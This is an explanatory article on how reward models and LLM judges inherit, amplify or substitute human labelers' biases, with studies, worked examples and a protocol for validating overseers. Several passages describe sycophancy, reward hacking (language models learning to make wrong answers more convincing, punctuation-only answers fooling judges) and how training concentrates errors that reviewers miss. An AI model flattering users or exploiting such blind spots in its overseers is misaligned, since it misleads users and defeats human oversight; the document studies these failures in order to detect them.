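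How quickly an overseer approaches this limit depends on the student and on the errors. In the OpenAI experiments, students learned errors sooner when a simple feature such as length marked them. Larger students and those trained with the confidence loss copied fewer errors. Training also adds little overlap when an overseer already shares its labelers' misconceptions. Goel and colleagues found that students gained more from supervisors whose mistakes were less like their own.

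The limited evidence from people fits the rule. In the CIFAR label study, most human mistakes were scattered, and classifiers copied few of them. In chess, the scattered blunders disappeared, but the predictable ones partly remained. The findings on model size and the confidence loss come only from small models acting as labelers, so they are the least certain to hold for human labelers.

A developer can apply the rule before any training. Several hundred labels with an answer key are enough for a first estimate of the labelers' error rate on each kind of item, with items grouped by features such as length, how confident they sound and whether they cite sources. Where that rate is above 50%, the developer should expect further training on the same labels to increase the overlap.

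## Testing a reward model for a known human bias

A developer who suspects a particular bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, can test for it without a full answer key. The developer collects pairs of answers that differ only in the suspected feature, then compares the reward model's choices with people's choices to see whether the model, the people, or both have the bias.

### The procedure

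For length, the test has four steps:

1. Find the training pairs in which one answer is clearly longer, and count how often the labelers chose it.
2. Build new pairs in which one answer is longer but contains no more useful information.
3. Ask people from the original labeler pool to choose between the two answers under the original instructions, and score the same pairs with the reward model.
4. Compare how often people and the model chose the longer answer, and how often they disagreed about the same pair.

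The first step can't establish a bias by itself, because longer answers often do contain more useful information. The second step removes that explanation.

A language model can write the new pairs, but it tends to change other things too, such as fixing clumsy phrasing. If it rewrites only one answer in each pair, those side effects appear only in that answer. The usual solution is to have the model lengthen the original answer, then shorten the result, and to compare these two rewritten versions.

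Somebody should still read the pairs, because a flattering rewrite may drop a correction the user needed, and a vague one can easily lose facts. In tests of vagueness, the two versions should be about equally long, with one making many general claims and the other explaining a few in detail. Tests of flattery need prompts in which the user states an opinion or belief, and the user should be right in some and wrong in others.

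### Four possible results

If the extra length adds nothing, an unbiased judge should not favor the longer answer. The table gives invented examples of the four results.

| Result | People's votes for the longer answer | Model's predicted preference for it |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | 60% | 50% |
| Inherited | 60% | 60% |
| Amplified | 60% | 75% |
| Model only | 50% | 70% |

Finding the same bias in people and the model doesn't prove that the model inherited it, so the experiment needs the controls described earlier, such as testing the model before training.

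The last column uses the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula instead of the model's choices, because counting choices can make an inherited bias look amplified. Suppose labelers choose the longer answer 60% of the time on every pair. A reward model that learns this exactly scores the longer answer about 0.4 points higher, so it ranks that answer first on 100% of pairs. Individual votes are a better comparison than majority votes for the same reason, since a majority of three labelers would choose the longer answer about 65% of the time.

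Small tests can't distinguish these results reliably. If people and the model disagree on 40% of pairs, the difference between their rates has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points with 100 pairs and 6 points with 400.

### Reward models that disagree with people

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues ran this kind of test on five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they used the double rewrite to build pairs for 100 questions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers judged the pairs for four features, while three of the researchers judged the pairs for vagueness because those questions required specialist knowledge. The researchers then compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three LLM judges.

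The results for the reward models differed greatly between features.

| Feature added | Reward models chose it | People chose it |
|---|---|---|
| List formatting | 89.5% | About as often |
| Flattery | Slightly less often than people | About 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much less often |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |

The models could have inherited their preference for lists, since people had it too. The models also preferred length and vagueness, but the people tested did not. Jargon doesn't fit any of the four results neatly, because people disliked it while the models were roughly neutral.

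On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Across the five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. Some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human verdicts, because the three raters were often split.

The flattery result shows why the test needs verdicts on individual pairs. The reward models chose flattering answers about as often as people did, but their verdicts differed from people's on 40.6% of pairs. Unrelated verdicts would have differed on about 50%. The LLM judges had a clearer bias, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time.

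The published prompt for removing list formatting is a copy of the one for removing flattery, which is another reason to check pairs by hand. This may be only a mistake in the appendix, but if the researchers used that prompt, the pairs for lists may have differed in other ways.

### Why this is not simple inheritance

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 of the reward models' training pairs. When only one answer used a list, the label favored it 65.5% of the time, and the figure for jargon was 54.4%. They suggest that the models amplified small imbalances like these. Amplification can't explain why the models favored longer answers, because length had a mildly negative correlation with preference in the training labels, similar to the one in the new human verdicts.

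Most of the training labels also did not come from humans. The tested reward models learned from a slightly revised version of the Skywork collection, which Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) describe in *Skywork-Reward*. In the original version, people labeled only 13,930 of the 81,973 pairs (17%), and GPT-4 or another reward model labeled the rest. Nearly half of the human-labeled pairs came from safety data, where the developers automatically preferred refusals of harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones. People's ratings of helpfulness determined the preference in the remaining 7,221 pairs, or 9% of the collection.

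The reward models may therefore have inherited some biases from AI labelers. For jargon, their rate of 47.5% is much closer to the 54.4% in the training labels than to the 20.9% among the people tested. The labels may also have favored jargon because it often appeared in better answers, whereas the test pairs isolated it.

AI labels can contain a bias even when the labeling instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the model Gemma chose between answers using written principles that explicitly discouraged flattery. A reward model fitted to those choices still gave flattery a positive weight.

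Reward models may still inherit biases from human labelers. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) planted a preference for flattery in the training data. A standard reward model generally did worse than alternatives designed to resist such biases, particularly when much of the data was contaminated. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a planted bias, but not that human labels contain one.

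### Whether human feedback teaches flattery

A common explanation for sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to flatter users, is that labelers reward agreement, the reward model learns this, and training makes the flattery worse. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this could happen. It cites a 2024 study by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers matching the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

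A small preference can have a large effect. In the simplest case, all answers that agree with the user's false belief get one score and all answers that correct it get another. Training then changes the odds of agreement as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(β × reward gap)

Here β measures how strongly training pushes the language model towards high scores. Suppose labelers prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 0.2, and the language model initially agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time. That rate rises to 41% at β = 5 and 65% at β = 10. In this example, the reward model has inherited the labelers' preference exactly, and all of the amplification happens when developers train the language model on its scores.

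The size of each preference matters, not just which answer labelers choose more often. If labelers favor agreement 55% of the time on nine pairs but only 5% of the time on a tenth, the average reward gap favors correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor agreement with a user who pushes a wrong answer to a factual question. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers sampled several answers and kept the one with the highest score, agreement increased on those questions and decreased on the others.

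*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) used only questions that each reward model answered correctly when the user made no suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models tested favored that answer between 24% and 63% of the time. The two studies show that reward models have the bias, but they can't show whether labelers caused it, because neither collected human verdicts on the same answers.

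In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) examined the human labels directly. They used a language model to grade how far each answer in three human preference datasets agreed with the user, from a strong challenge to explicit approval, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 answers, the model matched the human majority 92% of the time on whether agreement was inappropriate.

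The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that this weakens the broad claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But the results differed between datasets for invalid moral claims, which are a much better test of flattery than valid ones. People in Chatbot Arena clearly preferred responses that approved of such claims, while those in Community Alignment slightly preferred responses that challenged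 them.

The way people give feedback may explain part of this difference. Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of an open platform, who may choose the answers they like. Shapira and colleagues predict more bias when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the mistaken belief. The datasets differ in too many other ways for a comparison between them to test this prediction.

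Modest overall gaps don't rule out the earlier explanation either. Excluding the many pairs whose answers were equally agreeable, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. By the formula above, even a 55% preference can have a large effect if it extends to false claims. If users are mostly right in a dataset, a reward model trained on it could also learn to favor agreement in general, even though each label is reasonable. Testing the model on pairs where the user is wrong would reveal this.

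The Meta study compared naturally occurring answers, which may differ in quality as well as agreeableness. Its grader may also share some misconceptions with the labelers, in which case it would count agreement with a false claim as appropriate. The study examines only the labels, so it does not show what reward models learn from them.

It also tested a source of flattery that needs no human labels, the grading instructions given to an LLM judge. Some instructions emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness, while others played them down. After 1,000 training steps, a small language model trained with the first kind of instructions agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with the second. An LLM judge can therefore reward flattery because of how its developers wrote the instructions.

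### Comparing the model before and after training

Testing a reward model before and after it learns from a set of labels shows which preferences those labels changed. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) did this for 19 features at once, using 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of the features each text had. Two were target features, helpfulness and harmlessness, which the developers wanted the model to learn. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive tone, which it might learn by accident.

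The researchers then fitted this equation to the reward scores:

reward = baseline for the pair + sum of (feature imprint × 1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0) + error

A feature's imprint is the number of points it adds to the score when the other features stay the same. Training on the HH-RLHF human labels raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The training therefore weakened a preference for eloquence that the model already had. A test run only after training might wrongly suggest that the model had inherited this preference from the labelers. The preference didn't necessarily come from pretraining either, because the earlier version had already been trained on three other datasets.

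After training, the reward model scored the answer people had rejected higher in 26% of pairs, down from 43% before training. Revel and colleagues call this share alignment resistance. On 8% of pairs, the model agreed with people before training but not after. Where it disagreed with people both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo usually disagreed with them too. The two models may have shared a bias, or the human labels may have been wrong. The study had no independent answer key to show which.

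Another test changed the tone of a random 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%. When the test made the rejected answer sound more positive, the odds that the model would switch to it rose by 12%.

Some preferences do come from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* used a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and had reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as the answer. A Gemma-based model scored versions of "Love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer, trained on the same preferences, scored versions of "Freedom" highest. More generally, the Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The underlying language models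 already differed in the same way before reward training.

When the researchers trained their own models from both bases on identical data, the gap narrowed early, then stabilized about a third of the way through training. Removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, and models based on Qwen still differed from the other two even then. These tests mostly used one-word answers, so they show that values can persist through reward training but not how much this affects longer answers.

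The same design works for a suspected bias. If an evaluator trains two base models on the same labels and only one of the resulting reward models favors long answers, the difference must come from the base models. If both do, the evaluator still needs to test the base models, since both may have had the bias before training.

### Removing one bias can strengthen another

Developers can try to remove a bias by adding training pairs in which the biased answer loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for all five features, and average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Disagreement fell clearly only for jargon and vagueness. It rose slightly for lists and flattery, although 100 pairs per feature are too few to show that those increases were real.

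Correcting a bias can also create the opposite bias. Fein and colleagues gave reward models a correct answer and an incorrect answer to the same math problem, then made the correct one more than twice as long. An older model became more likely to choose the correct answer. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, became less likely to choose it.

Correcting one bias can shift optimization towards another, even when the correction works. Features such as length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together, and a language model in training can raise its score through any of them. If a developer penalizes one, the others become relatively better ways to score highly. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) showed this by training a small language model with a standard reward model and subtracting points for length. The table compares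 training with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs.

| Result after training | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens (words or parts of words) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

The penalty made answers shorter, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. The size of the loss is uncertain, as the range for accuracy under the strongest penalty is 29% to 52%. The model probably became more confident because expressions of doubt add length and reward models already give lower scores to answers that contain them. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt.

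A length penalty could also favor flattery. Lamparth and colleagues found that on posts where other Reddit users had judged the writer to be at fault, AI answers siding with the writer were about 125 characters shorter than answers that did not. However, flattery did not change significantly in their training experiment.

Repeating the paired test on the corrected reward model would show whether it still favors length, but not what a language model trained on its scores will do instead, because training produces answers that aren't in the fixed test set. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score from a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough evidence to make this distinction.

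The repeat therefore needs answers written after optimization:

1. Start with one language model and a fixed set of prompts. Optimize one copy with the original reward model and another with the corrected one. A cheaper option is to sample many answers to each prompt and keep the one that each reward model scores highest.
2. Compare the length, confidence and flattery of the resulting answers, and check their accuracy against an independent key.
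3. If an untargeted feature has increased, build new pairs for that feature from these answers and repeat the comparison with people.
4. Repeat the whole test with a second language model, because the same correction can have different effects on different models.

The correction has probably worked, at least for the features measured, if answers become shorter and more accurate without becoming more confident or flattering. If answers become shorter but also more confident and less accurate, the correction has replaced one bias with another.

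The test should compare answers to the same prompt, since optimization chooses between those answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested an existing length correction on five reward models. When answers to all prompts were pooled, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But within individual prompts, four of the five corrected models favored shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was larger than the original one.

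## Validating a reward model that may share its labelers' errors

Developers usually validate a reward model or LLM judge by measuring how often it agrees with human labels, and they often use the same score to choose between candidates. When a candidate shares the labelers' errors, those errors count as agreement, so the worse candidate can score higher.

### How agreement picks the wrong overseer

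In the running example, the overseer is 85% accurate and agrees with the labelers on 83% of answers. Suppose another candidate is 95% accurate and its errors are unrelated to the labelers' errors. It agrees with them when both are right (76% of answers) or both are wrong (1%), for a total of 77%. A developer who picks the candidate with the higher agreement will choose the first overseer, which makes three times as many errors.

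The table compares five possible overseers, all checked against the same labelers, who are 80% accurate.

| Overseer | Accuracy | Joint errors | Human agreement score | Wrong among agreed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 85% | 9% | 83% | 10.8% |
| Same accuracy, independent errors | 85% | 3% | 71% | 4.2% |
| More accurate, independent errors | 95% | 1% | 77% | 1.3% |
| No errors | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
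| Exact copy of the labelers | 80% | 20% | 100% | 20% |

Even an overseer with no errors would score lower than the one in the running example. The relation between the columns is simple:

accuracy = human agreement score + labelers' error rate − 2 × joint error rate

When two candidates are checked against the same labels, the one with the higher agreement score is more accurate only if its extra joint errors are less than half its lead in agreement. Here the lead is 6 points and the extra joint errors are 8 points, so the candidate with the higher score is less accurate. The score can also mislead a developer who is improving a single overseer. In the running example, correcting all 90 joint errors would raise accuracy to 94% but lower the agreement score to 74%.

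The last column matters to teams that accept a verdict whenever the overseer and a labeler agree. In the running example, 10.8% of those verdicts are wrong, compared with 4.2% for an equally accurate overseer with independent errors.

A judge can also agree with people fairly often without evaluating the content of the answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, built simple predictors that used only surface features, such as length, and tested them on five public sets of labels. Given the same pairs of answers as a judge, the predictors reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot test. One of the sets, RewardBench, had controlled for length by keeping preferred answers no longer than rejected ones, but this reversed the problem by making the shorter answer correct in 59.7% of pairs.

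### Tests for replacing annotators

In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose the Alt-Test, a statistical test for deciding when a model can replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and 50 to 100 items. The test leaves out one annotator at a time and checks, item by item, whether the model or that annotator agrees better with the rest. The model counts as winning if it does better than the annotator or falls short by less than a set margin, which reflects the model's lower cost and is 10 percentage points against crowdworkers and 20 against experts. A model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators, after a correction for running several tests. They tried six models on ten datasets, and at least one model passed on nine of the datasets.

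The Alt-Test requires the same people to label every item, which is rare in large projects. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove that requirement with a bootstrap:

1. Draw a random sample of items with replacement, and three human labels for each item.
2. Measure how far the three labels agree, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that allows more than two raters.
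3. Replace one label on each item with the model's label and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times. The model passes if disagreement (1 minus alpha) grows by less than a tenth in at least 95% of the repeats.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%) with the default prompt, and in 95 (47%) with each model's best prompt. Whether a model passed depended mainly on the dataset, and about 100 items were often enough for the test.

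One dataset, made up of small photographs, had correct labels that did not come from the annotators. People labeled 94% of them correctly. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works when human errors are mostly unrelated to one another, as they probably are for photographs like these.

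Shared blind spots are different, because both tests use the other annotators as the standard. In the earlier example, three labelers share a blind spot that makes them all wrong on the same 10% of items, and each also errs at random on one in nine of the rest. The table compares an overseer that has only the blind spot with one that makes no errors, assuming that half the answers are correct.

| Result | Overseer with the blind spot | Overseer with no errors |
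|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Agreement with each labeler | 90% | 80% |
| Alt-Test: does as well as the left-out labeler | 99.9% of items | 90% of items |
| AltRA-Test: alpha with the overseer on the panel | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Alpha among the labelers alone is 0.64, and the AltRA-Test's margin lets it fall to about 0.61. The overseer with the blind spot therefore passes easily. The perfect overseer is almost exactly at the limit, so it would usually fail a test with a few hundred items. It would probably pass the Alt-Test with that many items because of the margin, but with a lower score than the overseer that shares the blind spot.

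Omar and colleagues simulated a bias that people and the model share. Each item had four possible labels, and they chose one wrong label as a decoy. A simulated annotator who slipped gave the decoy half the time and otherwise picked a label at random, favoring common ones. The table shows how often each test passed models that were noisier or less noisy than the simulated people.

| Who favors the decoy | Test | Noisier models passed | Less noisy models passed |
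|---|---|---|---|
| People and model | AltRA-Test | 2% | 100% |
| People and model | Alt-Test | 1% | 98% |
| Only people | AltRA-Test | 2% | 91% |
| Only people | Alt-Test | 18% | 90% |

The AltRA-Test did well in both cases, but the simulation covers a narrower problem than a blind spot. The decoy affected which wrong label an annotator gave, but the errors still fell on random items. People and the model therefore had almost no tendency to fail on the same items, so their error consistency would be close to zero. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that a model shares with the annotators, and that every test that uses human labels as the reference has this limitation.

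### Whether more judges help

Another common safeguard is a panel of several models that vote. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information such a panel provides. The nine judges came from seven model families and dated from 2024 and 2025. They decided how one sentence bears on another, and the majority vote of 100 people served as the correct answer. Kohli used a formula from survey statistics:

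effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel is worth 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges of this kind cannot raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The labelers' and the overseer's errors in the running example have a correlation of 0.42, so by the same formula they are together worth 1.4 votes.

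The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, about the same as its best member (71.8%), whereas nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two related datasets and on RewardBench, the best single judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

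The obvious remedies did not work. Choosing one judge per family lowered the total to 1.93 votes because the best judges made many of the same errors, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when the weights came from the correct answers.

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels in the answer key, since many items are ambiguous. But the panel was worth only 2.67 votes on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The key is a human majority vote, so the main results can't show how often the panel shared a mistake with most people.

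Reward models in a panel can also share errors with each other if they were built on the same base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi et al., 2025) notes that more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench in December 2024 used a Llama 3 model as their base. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that groups of reward models with separate pretraining hold up better than groups that differ only in their later training, but that all their members still share some failures.

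A different voting rule can help if the direction of the bias is known. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models check feedback on students' faulty programs. The models typically accepted more than 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback. A majority vote rejected 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback whenever at least four models voted against it raised this to only 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of valid feedback.

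### Why optimization makes shared errors worse

The joint error rate is measured on an ordinary sample of answers, but training a language model on the reward model's scores makes any kind of answer that scores too highly more common. Human reviewers can interrupt this process when they notice the resulting mistakes, but they will not notice mistakes they also make.

An invented example shows the effect. At first, 98% of a language model's answers are correct, 1% contain a mistake that reviewers would catch, and 1% contain a mistake they would miss. The reward model scores both kinds of mistake half a point above correct answers. The table uses the earlier formula for how training changes the odds of an answer, with training strength β = 10.

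| Kind of answer | Before training | After training | After fixing what reviewers catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 98% | 24.8% | 39.8% |
| Wrong, reviewers catch it | 1% | 37.6% | 0% |
| Wrong, reviewers approve it | 1% | 37.6% | 60.2% |
| Approved by reviewers | 99% | 62.4% | 100% |

After the first round, reviewers reject more than a third of the answers. The developers collect new labels, retrain the reward model to score those mistakes low, and train the original language model again. Reviewers now approve every answer, although 60% are wrong. With weaker training, fewer answers would be wrong (11% at β = 5). In both cases, the average error rate before training (2%) is a poor predictor of the error rate afterward.

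Some evidence suggests this happens in practice. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Zhou in which a language model trained against a judge that had no reference answers learned to make wrong answers more convincing but no more accurate. Judges from other model families sometimes accepted these answers too. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows the growth of the gap between score and quality, but helps less with each round. Diminishing gains would be expected if a growing proportion of the remaining errors were ones that people share, but the decline could have other causes.

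Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute make the same argument about AI systems that do safety research. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates the remaining mistakes among those that reviewers are least likely to catch, but it does not measure the effect.

### Errors unlike human ones

Bowkis and colleagues also raise the opposite concern, that AI systems will make "alien mistakes" which people overlook because no person would make them. In their example, an AI doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it.

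AI overseers make some errors that people would not. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models* mentions judges that reward answers consisting only of punctuation. Chen and colleagues made small edits to scientific claims, such as removing a hedge, and had human annotators decide which edits made a claim go further beyond its evidence. Seven LLM judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the edits that should not have affected it, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that should have. The annotators had recognized these changes, so the judges were not simply copying human errors.

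Low overlap between the overseer's errors and the labelers' errors helps only if someone compares their verdicts. When labelers judge an answer without seeing the overseer's verdict, an error that only the overseer makes appears as a disagreement. A reviewer who only reads the overseer's explanation may accept the same error. The comparison can also miss errors that the test items don't trigger. For example, a punctuation-only answer probably won't appear in a test set until a language model has learned to produce one.

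An overseer can both share people's errors and make errors unlike theirs, so validation needs two checks. Checking for shared errors requires an answer key that does not depend on people's judgment, and checking for the other errors requires people to look at what the language model writes after training.

### A validation protocol

The steps below go from measuring the problem to finding its cause, and then to checking whether training has made it worse.

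1. Build an independent answer key for a random sample of items, using people or programs that have seen neither the labelers' verdicts nor the overseer's. This gives the true accuracy of both, and developers should use it in place of the agreement score to choose between candidates. Report where the key came from and how many items had no single correct answer.

2. Audit agreed verdicts for joint errors. A complete key already covers them in the test set, but verdicts from everyday use need a regular random audit. Report the number checked as well as the number wrong, because a clean audit of 200 verdicts still allows an error rate of about 1.5%.

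3. Measure the overlap and give an interval for it. Report kappa together with the share of the overseer's errors that the labelers also make, which a comparison with the labelers would miss.

4. Divide the results into slices, such as answers that cite a source, and separate false accepts from false rejects. In Jain and colleagues' study, only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that approved everything would have been more than 92% accurate. Slices also help to predict what training will exploit. In *CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual reward models for robots, a failure stayed hidden on the very subset of cases that optimization amplifies. Report every slice examined, including those that showed nothing.

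5. Run the labeler swap. If each copy of the overseer shares more errors with its own labelers than with the other group, different labelers or corrected labels should help. If there is no such difference, the other controls described earlier can help to narrow down the cause. Report the variation between training runs as well as the effect.

6. Repeat the measurements after optimization, on new answers from the trained language model, as *EvoRS* (2026) also recommends. If the reward rises while accuracy against the key falls, the language model is exploiting errors in the reward model. If reviewers' approval also rises, they are probably missing the same errors. Report how far training went, because a result after light training says little about heavy training.

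For the running example, the results before optimization could look like this.

| Measure | Result | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Human agreement score | 83% | 81–85% |
| Labelers' accuracy | 80% | 77–82% |
| Overseer's accuracy | 85% | 83–87% |
| Wrong among agreed verdicts | 10.8% | 9–13% |
| Error consistency (kappa) | 0.41 | 0.34–0.49 |
| Share of the overseer's errors that labelers share | 60% | 52–68% |
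| Overseer's error rate on incorrect answers that cite a source | 45% | 36–55% |
| Excess errors shared with its own labelers, per 1,000 answers | 18 | 9–27 |

A team that can't run all six steps should start with a random audit of agreed verdicts and repeat it after optimization. The labeler swap is the easiest to postpone, because it explains the overlap but isn't needed to detect it.

### When preference is the target

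Sometimes the labelers' judgment is the correct answer. If developers want to know which of two page layouts people like, or which tone they find friendlier, no expert can overrule the people asked. Omar and colleagues defend their test by pointing out that human judgment defines the right label in many tasks. For such tasks, the human agreement score measures the right thing, and an overseer that reproduces its labelers' tastes is working as intended.

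Researchers can recognize these cases by asking whether labelers would keep their choice after learning all the relevant facts. A labeler who prefers a shorter answer probably would, but one who chose an answer because it cited a source would probably change their mind on learning that the source does not exist. That second choice was partly a factual error. Many comparisons mix taste and fact in this way.

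Agreement still needs careful measurement when preference is the target, because people's preferences often vary so much that passing a test means little. Alpha between people was below 0.2 on most of the preference datasets that Omar and colleagues used. In their simulations, a model that answered at random passed the AltRA-Test between 62% and 92% of the time when alpha was below 0.05, but never when alpha was above 0.1. They recommend using the test only when people's alpha is at least 0.2.

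Averaging over annotators can also hide whose preferences the overseer follows. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all 123 annotators. When they required a pass in each of 13 groups by age, education, gender and race, only one model passed, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators. The failures were narrow, and with so many groups some could be due to chance. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) found a related problem when LLM judges rated code summaries. On items where people disagreed, comparing the judges with pooled human labels often made the judges appear to match or surpass people.

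The rating format also affects how much people and an LLM judge appear to agree. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) examines ratings where more than one answer is reasonable. A person who finds both "toxic" and "not toxic" defensible has to pick one, and an LLM judge in the same position may tend to pick the other. They then appear to disagree even though they interpret the text the same way. In a test with five commercial models, the judge selected by the usual agreement measures performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allows for several reasonable answers. Asking people to mark every answer they find reasonable avoids much of this problem.
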